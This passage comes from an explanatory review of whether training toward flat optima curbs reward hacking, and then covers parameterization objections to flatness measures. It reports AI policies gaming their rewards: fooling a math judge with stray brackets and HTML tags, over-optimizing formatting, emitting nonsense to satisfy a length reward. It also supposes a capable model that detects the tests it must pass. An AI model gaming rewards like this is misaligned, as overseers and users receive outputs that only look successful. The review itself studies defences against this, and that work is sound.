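The cycles in the first experiment come from reference resets. The KL penalty is usually measured from the same reference throughout training, but with resets, the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reset whenever the reward stalled, to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward. Ackermann and colleagues reset every 200 steps and deliberately kept training after the reward had levelled off, because the gradient shrank most then. They regard resets as an indirect form of gradient regularization, because ordinary gradient descent already drifts mildly towards regions with small gradients, and a long stage between resets gives it time to do so.

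The table gives win rates, the share of test posts for which the 8-billion-weight model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot on three of the four models, and the smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. Resets made no real difference on Qwen 1.5B, where the fixed reference already did very well.

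There is a simpler explanation for these gains, which is that resets merely weaken the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has a known form: it multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to one. Repeating this for $k$ stages, with each stage's result as the next reference, gives

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(a \mid s)\, e^{\tilde R(s,a)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{k \tilde R(s,a)/\beta}.$$

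This is the optimum for a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Five stages at $\beta = 0.3$ should therefore reach the same optimum as one long stage at $\beta = 0.06$.

Ackermann and colleagues reject this explanation because weakening the penalty didn't reproduce the gains. None of the fixed strengths they tried on Pythia 1B, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched resets. Lowering the penalty in steps, to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$, while keeping the original reference, worked better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets. They also compared resets at a penalty strength of 0.3 with a fixed reference at 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were roughly equal, as expected from the algebra, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets.

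So resets do more than weaken the penalty, but the extra effect isn't necessarily flatness. The algebra assumes that every stage reaches its optimum, but 200 steps may be too few for that, so two procedures with the same optimum can still produce different policies. In their discussion of the stepped penalty, Ackermann and colleagues give a reason that doesn't mention flatness. After a reset, the penalty holds the policy near the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model doesn't. Longer stages also gave a better trade-off between true reward and distance from the original model. That fits the flatness account, since the gradient keeps shrinking after the reward has levelled off, but it would also fit any other benefit of letting the policy settle before the reference moves.

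### Penalizing the gradient directly

Explicit gradient regularization is a cleaner test because it can replace the KL penalty altogether. Ackermann and colleagues first tried this on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, supplied the preferences for the reward model and later compared the trained policies' responses with reference responses. These are the win rates for Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes:

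| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization scored highest at every model size, but it beat the next best method by less than two points at the two smaller sizes. The 1.5B results cover three runs of the whole process, each with a new initial policy and a new reward model. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. The KL penalty's results ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the runs, so the initial policy and reward model mattered much more than the choice of regularizer. In the run with the most accurate reward model, reference resets did best, with 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient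 regularization. This is roughly what one would expect if gradient regularization mainly protects against an inaccurate reward model. No repeats are reported for the 3B model, where the gain was largest.

The effect is much larger on GSM8K, the set of school math problems on which an unregularized policy learned to fool its judge with brackets and HTML tags. The true reward here is test-set accuracy, which can be measured without a model. Ackermann and colleagues trained each policy with rewards from either a rule that checks the final answer or the 1.5B judge.

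| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The last column shows the most striking case of hacking in any of these papers. Without regularization, training on the judge's scores reduced the model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, and gradient regularization did better still. The 1.5B figures have no error bars, but the 0.5B figures are averages over three runs with standard deviations of at most 3.8 points, so the gap between 41.0% and 24.2% is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the unregularized runs, the gradient also began to grow around when hacking began, as the theory predicts.

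Gradient regularization didn't fully make up for the bad judge. At both sizes, the regularized policy trained on the judge's scores was less accurate than an unregularized policy trained on the rule. A better judge also helped. A 0.5B policy with a 4B judge and no regularization did about as well as one with the 1.5B judge and gradient regularization, and the two took almost the same time to train (88 and 84 minutes).

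The rule-based reward didn't use a judge that the policy could exploit, but points for formatting were still easier to earn than points for correct answers. Correct formatting was worth up to 3 points and a correct answer up to 2. The unregularized policy got closer to the maximum formatting score, while the policy trained with gradient regularization formatted slightly worse and answered more problems correctly. Ackermann and colleagues describe the excessive focus on formatting as a kind of reward hacking.

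They make the same claim about a result on MATH, a collection of harder problems, but the evidence there is weaker. A 1.5B model reached 54.8% without regularization and 57.6% with it. Between step 250 and step 1,000, the unregularized model's accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on the easiest rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, both rose. But falling accuracy on new problems late in training can also be a sign of overfitting, and flat optima were linked to less overfitting before they were linked to less reward hacking.

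### Flattening the reward over images

All of these methods flatten the return over the policy's weights. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) compared this with flattening the reward over the model's outputs. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image over many small steps. Kim and Sim fine-tuned several of them to raise the score of HPSv2, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. Their training methods send gradients from the reward model back through the image to the weights, so training can find the pixel changes that raise the score fastest. Kim and Sim compared the resulting hacks to adversarial examples, which are nearly invisible changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it.

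Their measure of sharpness for an image $x$ is the largest drop in reward within a small distance $\rho$ of it:

$$\tilde R(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \tilde R(x + \epsilon)$$

While fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, they tracked this quantity along with scores from PickScore and ImageReward, two other reward models not used in the training. Sharpness correlated at $-0.80$ with PickScore and $-0.67$ with ImageReward, so images that scored lower on these models tended to come from sharper regions of the training reward. As with the summarization curves, the data come from a single training run, during which sharpness could have risen and quality fallen for unrelated reasons.

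Kim and Sim then trained on the lowest nearby reward instead of the reward itself. To flatten the reward in image space, they moved the finished image a short step in the direction that lowered its score and trained on the score there. To flatten it in weight space, they did the same to the model's weights, which amounts to SAM. They tried these separately and together on top of four existing fine-tuning methods.

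With the AlignProp method, image-space flattening raised PickScore from 20.35 to 21.22, weight-space flattening raised it to 21.43, and both together raised it to 21.53. With DRTune, either kind alone lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.91 to 21.83, and weight-space flattening also lowered the training reward. Combining them gave the best result on every score with all four methods, but neither kind was consistently better than the other.

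In most of these comparisons, the training reward also rose. When Kim and Sim used both kinds of flattening with AlignProp, it rose from 25.1 to 32.0. A change that raises the training reward and the other scores together may simply have made training more effective. AlignProp without flattening did show some hacking, since it raised the training reward above the original model's but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.35. Flattening reversed that drop.

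The evaluation is also weaker than in the mathematics experiments, because PickScore and ImageReward are themselves reward models and may share some of HPSv2's errors. Kim and Sim added a comparison by 17 people, which they describe as too small to be conclusive.

### Training a population of perturbed models

Evolution strategies flatten the return without penalizing anything, because they maximize the average reward of many randomly perturbed copies of the model. Qiu and colleagues compared them with GRPO on a task that invites hacking. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights to answer questions concisely, with the reward

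$$\tilde R = -\big|\,\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\,\big|,$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $s$ is the shortest correct answer, and len counts characters. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the answer is right. The training set had just two questions, one of them "Solve: 3 + 5 =", and the test set had eight. Each method ran four times, for 1,000 iterations, with 30 responses per question at each iteration.

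With no KL penalty or a very weak one ($\beta = 0.01$), GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies never hacked the reward, although they were trained without a KL penalty, and they stayed closer to the original model. At a mean reward of about 0.92, their KL divergence from the original was 0.81, compared with 1.59 for a GRPO setting with a mean reward of 0.91. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, and they left the hacked models out of their averages.

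Their flatness explanation builds on a 2018 paper, *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, in which Lehman and colleagues trained a network of about 167,000 weights once with evolution strategies and once with a method that estimates the gradient for a single setting of the weights. The network trained with evolution strategies was more robust to random changes to its weights. This result supports the claim that training on a population finds flatter solutions. The explanation also assumes that hacks are rarely flat.

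The conciseness task isn't a good test of that assumption because its reward gives full marks to any string of the right length, so a nonsense answer isn't a narrow peak surrounded by low scores. Qiu and colleagues' other explanation, that GRPO chooses every word randomly, may fit the result better. In their version of evolution strategies, each perturbed copy always picks its most likely next word, so it can discover the hack only if the perturbation makes nonsense the most likely output. They didn't measure flatness in this experiment, and they say their smoothing hypothesis still lacks direct evidence.

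### Robustness and diversity

Lee and Yoon measured flatness but not reward hacking. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, to train three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained each robot with and without SAM, ran each version with five random seeds, and tested the policies with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to every action.

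| Robot | Largest curvature, PPO | Largest curvature, with SAM | Return kept under noise, PPO | Return kept under noise, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 31% | 76% |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 12% | 40% |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 46% | 61% |

SAM gave flatter maxima and more robust policies on all three robots, and the robot with the largest drop in curvature had the largest gain in robustness. The SAM policies also performed better under most changes to the robot's body and surroundings. With a torso 20% heavier than in training, the PPO walker's return fell from 4,957 to 782, while the SAM walker's rose from 5,205 to 5,284. Slightly lower friction barely changed HalfCheetah's return, with or without SAM.

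In a test that seems closer to reward hacking, Lee and Yoon added Gaussian noise to the reward during training and then evaluated the policies on the clean reward. HalfCheetah lost 1,132 points from the noise with PPO and 540 with SAM, and the other two robots also lost less with SAM. But this noise averages to zero whatever the robot does, whereas a hackable reward has errors that consistently favour certain behaviour. The result therefore shows that SAM learns better from a noisy reward, but not whether it resists a biased one. The SAM policies also had higher returns before any disturbance, so some of their robustness may come from having learned the task better.

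*Flat-RLVR*, from October 2026, adds SAM to GRPO and two of its variants for mathematical reasoning, to preserve the variety of a model's answers. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few solutions that were already likely and to suppress rarer correct ones, which the paper calls distribution sharpening. This sharpness of the output distribution is different from sharpness of the return over the weights. The paper reports a gain in Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, with no loss of accuracy on single attempts. Pass@256 doesn't measure hacking, but the result suggests another way flat training could reduce it, since a policy that spreads its probability over many kinds of response is slower to concentrate it on a hack.

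### Other explanations for the gains

The experiments in which hacking did fall changed more than flatness. Gradient regularization also changes the size of the steps that training takes. Writing the penalty as $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2$, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla J(\theta) - \gamma\, \nabla^2 J(\theta)\, \nabla J(\theta).$$

With a single weight, a slope of 1 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the step is 0.5 if the second derivative is 5 and 1.5 if it is $-5$. The penalty therefore slows training where the return is accelerating and speeds it up near a maximum. The return may well be accelerating when a policy has just discovered a hack. Gradient regularization could then delay hacking in a run of fixed length, even if the hack is perfectly flat once reached. The Adam optimizer, which Ackermann and colleagues used, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient and would cancel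 some of this slowing, but probably not all.

Comparing policies that have moved equally far from the original model would help separate the two effects. Ackermann and colleagues do this for reference resets, but their main results for gradient regularization compare final scores. Kim and Sim used FID, a standard distance between sets of images, to measure how far their models' images had drifted from the originals. With a fine-tuning method called ReFL, flattening reduced the distance from 76 to 49, so part of the gain may come from changing the model less. With DRTune, the distance rose slightly, from 89 to 93, and the scores still improved, so a smaller change can't explain that improvement.

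Early stopping is a problem for the AlpacaFarm results in particular. Ackermann and colleagues used the win rate during training to decide when to stop those runs, and stopping this way is itself a defence against hacking. In one of the three 1.5B runs, they stopped training with gradient regularization after 8.5 minutes and training with the KL penalty after 41 minutes. They present this as faster learning, which it may be, but a run that ends at its best point can't show whether the policy would have started hacking later. The curves for the mathematics judge are better evidence because they show the unregularized policy getting worse while the regularized one doesn't.

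Tuning could have favoured either method. On AlpacaFarm, they tried five strengths of the KL penalty and three of gradient regularization for the two smaller models, which if anything helps the KL penalty. They used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for gradient regularization and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for everything else, because each did best at its own value. In the mathematics experiments, they carried over one strength for each method without tuning it. The KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by about 8 points under the rule-based reward and barely helped the model under the judge, so its strength was probably wrong for at least one of the two rewards. A tuned penalty might narrow the gap between 24.2% and 41.0%.

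Ackermann and colleagues report a less favourable result in the appendix. In theory, the regularizer's second gradient should use fresh responses from the shifted policy, but reusing the old ones takes less compute. They compared the two on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, using one random seed per setting. Reusing responses reached 58.4% at best, while fresh responses reached only 53.0%, which they attribute to noisier gradients. If the runs are comparable, both versions of explicit gradient regularization did worse than an ordinary KL penalty, which reached 62.2% with the same model and task, and far worse than resets, which reached 78.1%.

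Finally, the models are small and their hacks are simple. Ackermann and colleagues used policies with at most 3 billion weights, and Qiu and colleagues saw hacking in a 7-billion-weight model trained on two questions. The hacks in both papers are stray brackets, invented tags and nonsense symbols, which are small changes to a short response. Hacks like these are the most likely to be fragile. A capable model could instead use a deliberate strategy, such as writing code that recognizes the tests it has to pass, and could carry it out in many different wordings. None of these experiments includes a hack of that kind.

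## The objection that flatness depends on how the policy is parameterized

The gradient norms, curvatures and random weight shifts in these experiments are all defined on the policy's raw weights. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that such measures can change without limit while the network's behaviour stays exactly the same. They doubted that flatness could explain why networks trained by supervised learning do well on new data. But their argument applies whenever the loss depends on the weights only through the function that the network computes. The return also depends on the weights in this way, because two policies that give every action the same probability earn the same reward. Their results therefore carry over to the return, with maxima in place of minima.

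### Rescaling a two-layer network

Take a network with one hidden layer of rectified units and no bias terms. Write $\theta_1$ for the weights into the hidden layer and $\theta_2$ for the weights out of it. For any positive $\alpha$, a rectified unit satisfies $\mathrm{relu}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$, so

$$\mathrm{relu}\big(x \cdot \alpha\theta_1\big)\cdot \alpha^{-1}\theta_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x \cdot \theta_1)\cdot\theta_2.$$

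As $\alpha$ varies, the point $(\alpha\theta_1, \alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$ traces a curve in weight space along which the network computes the same function. Each hidden unit can also have its own factor (*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, 2026), so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 independent rescalings. Bias terms don't prevent this, since a hidden unit's bias can scale with its incoming weights.

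The loss is constant along the curve: $L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = L(\alpha\theta_1, \alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta_1$ produces a factor of $\alpha$ on the right, and differentiating with respect to $\theta_2$ produces a factor of $\alpha^{-1}$. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two layers' gradients at the original weights, the gradient at the rescaled weights is

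$$\nabla L(\alpha\theta_1, \alpha^{-1}\theta_2) = \big(\alpha^{-1} g_1,\; \alpha\, g_2\big).$$

Differentiating again gives the Hessian, in blocks for the two layers:

$$H(\alpha\theta_1, \alpha^{-1}\theta_2) = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha^{-2} H_{11} & H_{12} \\ H_{21} & \alpha^{2} H_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the first layer's weights are ten times larger, so a shift of a given size there has a tenth of its former effect. The second layer's weights are ten times smaller, so the same shift there has ten times its former effect.

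The squared gradient, which gradient regularization penalizes, becomes

$$\alpha^{-2}\|g_1\|^2 + \alpha^2\|g_2\|^2.$$

If neither gradient is zero, this grows without limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero or to infinity. It is smallest at $\alpha^2 = \|g_1\|/\|g_2\|$, where it equals $2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|$. Rescaling can therefore make any such point look arbitrarily steep, but it cannot make the point look flatter than this minimum allows.

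Dinh and colleagues use the unlimited growth to prove that the loss of such a network, unless it is constant, can't be Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that no single number limits its slope everywhere. This doesn't refute the argument that gradient regularization leads to flat maxima, because that argument requires a small gradient only in a neighbourhood of the maximum. But the size of the gradient there depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights the policy has.

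### Volume, curvature and worst loss

All three definitions of flatness run into trouble, though in different ways.

Under the volume definition, every minimum of the two-layer network is infinitely flat, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Suppose, for example, that the network has only two weights, and that the loss depends only on their product $w_1w_2$ and stays within the tolerance while the product is between 0.5 and 1.5. For a given positive $w_1$, the acceptable values of $w_2$ run from $0.5/w_1$ to $1.5/w_1$, a range of width $1/w_1$. The area of the low-loss region between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = A$ is then $\ln A$, which grows without limit as $A$ increases, so the whole region has infinite area.

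The general proof starts with a small box of low loss around the minimum. Rescaling multiplies the box's volume by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the layers differ in size, a suitable $\alpha$ makes the volume arbitrarily large. If they are the same size, every rescaled box has the same volume, and spacing out the values of $\alpha$ gives infinitely many boxes that don't overlap. In both cases the boxes lie in one connected region of low loss, so that region has infinite volume. This result depends on including weights of every size, because the region's volume within any fixed distance of the origin is finite.

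Curvature can distinguish between minima, but rescaling can change it by almost any amount. At a minimum whose Hessian isn't zero, at least one diagonal entry is positive. Suppose an entry in the first layer's block equals 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it becomes 10,000. The largest eigenvalue is then at least 10,000, because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than any diagonal entry. The trace grows too. So for any such minimum that does well on new data, there is another that does equally well and is arbitrarily sharp.

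Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deep network's layers can make many directions sharp at once, which answers the reply that a few sharp directions are harmless as long as most are flat. Each layer can have a separate factor as long as the factors multiply to 1. Shrinking the weights in every layer except the smallest, and enlarging the smallest layer's weights to compensate, raises many Hessian eigenvalues. If the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $n$ weights, at least $r - n$ eigenvalues can exceed any chosen threshold. For example, a network with layers of 10,000, 10,000 and 100 weights and a Hessian of rank 5,000 can have at least 4,900 sharp directions. Bias terms in deep networks can reduce this number.

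When flatness is measured by the worst loss within a radius $r$, the first layer can be shrunk until its weights have length exactly $r$. The ball of radius $r$ around the new weights then includes a point where the first layer is zero and the network gives the same output for every input. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least the loss of the best constant prediction, however good the network is.

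The sharpness score in Keskar and colleagues' batch-size experiments is a little harder to manipulate, because it lets larger weights move further. But it also lets every weight move by at least a fixed amount, which is enough for the same trick to work. Keskar and colleagues also had a version that searches for the worst loss only within a random subspace, and Dinh and colleagues could not find a rescaling that manipulates it.

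### Arbitrary changes of coordinates

Rescaling is possible only because of how rectified units work. The second half of the objection applies to any network. Describe the weights with new coordinates $\psi$, where $\theta = h(\psi)$ for some invertible smooth function $h$. At a minimum, the Hessian in the new coordinates is

$$\hat H(\psi) = J_h^\top\, H(\theta)\, J_h,$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. With a single weight, this just multiplies the curvature by the squared slope of $h$. Suppose that a loss has two minima, both with curvature 1. If $h$ has slope 0.1 near the first and slope 10 near the second, their curvatures become 0.01 and 100. Neither function has changed, but one minimum now looks 10,000 times sharper than the other.

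In an appendix, Dinh and colleagues construct coordinate changes that affect only a small ball around one minimum, which lets them change how a finite set of minima rank by sharpness. They conclude that flatness "can not be divorced from the particular parametrization". Kristiadi and colleagues agree that this holds for the Hessian as people normally use it, but show that its determinant, trace and eigenvalues become invariant if the rule for measuring distance changes along with the coordinates.

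Some common coordinates can mislead in much the same way as coordinates designed to do so. Weight normalization writes a weight vector as $w = s\,v/\|v\|$, where $s$ sets the length of $w$ and $v$ sets only its direction, so the length of $v$ has no effect on the network. Making $v$ ten times longer divides the gradient with respect to $v$ by 10 and the curvature by 100. Unlike in the two-layer network, no other layer becomes more sensitive in exchange. Rescaling $v$ can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily sharp with respect to $v$.

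Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the description-length argument for flat minima, whose formal version uses a KL divergence between distributions over weights. A KL divergence stays the same when the coordinates change, because both distributions change together. But flatness measures how much the loss changes within a fixed distance in weight space, and that distance depends on the coordinates.

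### One policy with two sets of weights

A policy with two weights shows what this means for reward. Let the mean action be

$$\mu(s) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 s),$$

with fixed Gaussian noise around it, as in the proofs by Lee and Yoon and Ackermann and colleagues. Suppose the state is always $s = 1$, and the return stays at its maximum as long as the mean action is within 0.5 of its current value. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give a mean action of 1, so they define the same policy.

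For positive $w_1$, the mean action is $w_1w_2$ and its Jacobian is $(w_2, w_1)$. The flat radius is the distance the weights can move in any direction before the return falls. To a first approximation, this is 0.5 divided by the norm of the Jacobian.

| | Weights $(1, 1)$ | Weights $(10, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean action | 1 | 1 |
| Jacobian | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.1, 10)$ |
| Norm of the Jacobian | 1.41 | 10.0 |
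| Flat radius | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Norm times radius | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By flat radius, the weights $(1, 1)$ are seven times flatter than $(10, 0.1)$. A test with random weight shifts, like the one Ackermann and colleagues used, would show an even larger difference. With Gaussian shifts of standard deviation 0.05 in each weight, about one shift in three lowers the return at $(10, 0.1)$. At $(1, 1)$, a shift would have to be about seven standard deviations from the mean to lower it. In a test of 32 random shifts, the return would therefore almost certainly fall at least once at $(10, 0.1)$ and never at $(1, 1)$.

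The gradient penalty can also differ. At the maximum the gradient is zero for both sets of weights, but if the return had a slope of 1 in the action, as it might earlier in training, the squared gradient norm would be $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This is 2 for the first set of weights and about 100 for the second, so the penalty is about 50 times larger for an identical policy. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) illustrates the same effect in a linear network with two weights, where the gradient norm changes along a curve on which the function stays constant.

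The product of the Jacobian norm and the flat radius is 0.5 for both sets of weights, which is the distance the mean action can move before the policy loses reward. The robustness that matters is therefore a property of the policy's actions, and it can't be determined from the flat radius without the Jacobian.

With more than one action dimension, even the guarantee from flatness depends on the weights. The proof supports a robust radius of about $m\mathcal{E}$, where $m$ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian and $\mathcal{E}$ is the flat radius. For example, a robot might have two joints, each with its own pair of weights, and a return that stays constant while the joint actions together move less than 0.5. If both pairs are $(1, 1)$, both singular values are 1.41 and $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.35, so the guaranteed radius is 0.5, which is correct. If one pair changes to $(10, 0.1)$, the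 singular values become 10 and 1.41, and $\mathcal{E}$ falls to 0.05. The guaranteed radius is then only 0.07, although the robot moves exactly as before.

Raw flatness can also rank a hack above an honest policy. Suppose an error in the proxy reward creates a second, narrower peak at an action of $-1$, where the return falls once the mean action moves by 0.1. A policy with weights $(1, -1)$ sits on that peak with a flat radius of 0.07. The honest policy has a radius of only 0.05 if its weights are $(10, 0.1)$, so the hack looks flatter, even though the honest policy tolerates five times as much disturbance to its actions.

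Robustness measured in actions still depends on the choice of coordinates. Dinh and colleagues point out that rescaling or otherwise transforming a network's input data changes how sensitive the network appears to be to small changes in that data. Similarly, whether a robot tolerates a disturbance of length 0.5 depends on the units used for each joint. Engineers can choose the units to match the disturbances they expect.

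### Symmetries in transformers

The language models in the reward-hacking experiments are transformers, which are more complicated than a stack of rectified layers. Their main component is attention, which lets the model combine information from different words. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every word. It compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each word gets, and then mixes the values accordingly. In matrix form, a head's output is

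$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\big)\, X W_V W_O^\top,$$

where the rows of $X$ represent the words and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. The query and key matrices matter only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$, so any invertible matrix applied to one cancels if its inverse, suitably transposed, is applied to the other. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling is the special case in which the invertible matrix multiplies everything by one number.

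| Change to a transformer's weights | Is the function unchanged? | Can raw flatness change? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply queries by $\alpha$, divide keys by $\alpha$ | Exactly | Yes |
| Apply an invertible matrix to values and its inverse to outputs | Exactly | Yes, unless the matrix is a rotation |
| Multiply a normalization layer's gain and bias by $\alpha$, divide the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ | Exactly | Yes |
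| Multiply a linear layer that feeds straight into normalization by $\alpha$ | Almost exactly | Yes |
| Rescale two layers on either side of a GELU unit | Only approximately | Yes |
| Rotate the representation that all layers share | Exactly, with RMSNorm | No |

"Exactly" here refers to the mathematics. Computers round their results, but *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) cites a proof and tests by Wang and Wang in which valid transformations of this kind preserved a transformer's outputs to machine precision.

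The attention symmetries depend on how the model encodes word order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) studies rotary position encoding, which is now common in large models and rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on each word's position. These rotations sit between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so most invertible matrices inserted there no longer cancel. Those that still cancel can only rotate and scale the coordinates in pairs. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the freedom in the queries and keys from 16,384 numbers to 128, while the values and outputs keep all 16,384. Tran and colleagues also proved that, for almost all settings of the weights, an attention layer's only other symmetry is reordering its heads.

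*GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses rotations to make models easier to compress, ignores the remaining query-key symmetries because they are too few to help. But a single one can be enough to change flatness. Scaling one pair of coordinates up in the queries and down in the keys can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large, as long as the return has some curvature in those key weights. Rotations don't have this effect because they preserve distances between sets of weights. This includes the symmetry described in *ARO* (2026), which rotates the shared representation running through all the layers. That symmetry relies on RMSNorm, a normalization layer that divides a vector by its typical size, and holds once the layer's gain has been absorbed into the next layer's weights.

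How much of a transformer is redundant in this way depends on its design. da Silva and colleagues calculate that the symmetries make half the parameters of a self-attention layer redundant when the layer has no rotary encoding and a single head as wide as the whole layer. If the same layer is divided into $h$ heads, the redundant share is $1/(2h)$, or about 3% with 16 heads. Measured sharpness can still change a lot when the share is small, because one redundant direction is enough, as in the two-weight policy.

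*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) lists the rescalings in image transformers outside attention. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to the rectified unit, for which rescaling is not exact. Doubling an input of 1 and halving GELU's output gives 0.98 instead of 0.84, so a large rescaling would noticeably change the network. Many recent language models instead use gated units, which multiply the output of a smooth function by a second, linear signal. Doubling the weights for the linear signal and halving those of the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so these models have an exact rescaling.

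Normalization layers remove the overall scale of their input, so the weights just before such a layer behave almost exactly like $v$ in weight normalization. The small difference arises because implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

These symmetries affect the part of the network that gradient regularization acts on. Ackermann and colleagues perturb the weights of the transformer blocks, which contain the attention and normalization layers, but not the input embeddings or output layer. Training a low-rank adapter instead wouldn't avoid the problem. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and da Silva and colleagues point out that these two matrices have the same symmetry as queries and keys.

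### How far the objection reaches

The objection proves that flatness in the raw weights is not a property of the policy, so it can't be necessary for robustness. If a robust policy allows one of these rescalings, and its maximum has some curvature in the affected weights, rescaling can make the maximum arbitrarily sharp while leaving the policy equally robust. A sharp maximum is therefore not in itself evidence of reward hacking, and comparing the raw sharpness of two policies can give the wrong answer about which is more robust.

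It is less clear whether raw flatness could still be sufficient for robustness. In the two-weight policy, rescaling can't make a fragile policy very flat, because $(1, 1)$ is already the flattest version. A policy with a mean action of 1 that tolerates an action shift of only 0.1 never has a flat radius much above 0.07. But that limit depends on the size of the mean action and the structure of the network. Where a normalization layer or a change of coordinates removes that limit, a small gradient or curvature in the affected weights gives no information about the policy by itself.

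Despite this objection, the flatness found by training may still be informative. Dinh and colleagues derived their sharp minima mathematically, by rescaling a given minimum or changing its coordinates, and didn't show that training would reach them. They accept that, in earlier experiments, the minima that did well on new data tended to be flatter. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) also proves that the gradient is always perpendicular to the directions that leave the function unchanged, which gives some reason to think training won't move among the rescaled versions of a network. If training tends to produce networks with similarly balanced layers, differences in their raw flatness could reflect differences in robustness, just as the flat radius correctly ranks two-weight policies whose Jacobians have the same norm.

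## Measures of flatness that survive reparameterization

Raw flatness measures the effect of moving the weights a fixed distance, but that effect depends on how the weights are scaled. A measure can avoid this problem if the size of a "small" shift changes with the weights. Researchers have tried defining a small shift as a percentage of each weight, as a change in the network's outputs, or as a distance between functions instead of weights. The local learning coefficient does not require a fixed size. Each of these measures gives the same value for the two-weight policy at $(1, 1)$ and at $(10, 0.1)$, but they differ in which of two different policies they rank as flatter.

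### Scaling the region to the weights

Under function-preserving rescaling, a weight that becomes ten times larger also tolerates shifts ten times larger. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, therefore let each weight move in proportion to its own size. Their adaptive sharpness is

$$\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\delta\| \le r} L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta), \qquad T_\theta = \mathrm{diag}\big(|\theta_1|, \dots, |\theta_k|\big).$$

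Dividing each shift by the size of its weight turns the ball of shifts used in ordinary sharpness into an ellipsoid that is long in the directions of large weights and short in the directions of small ones.

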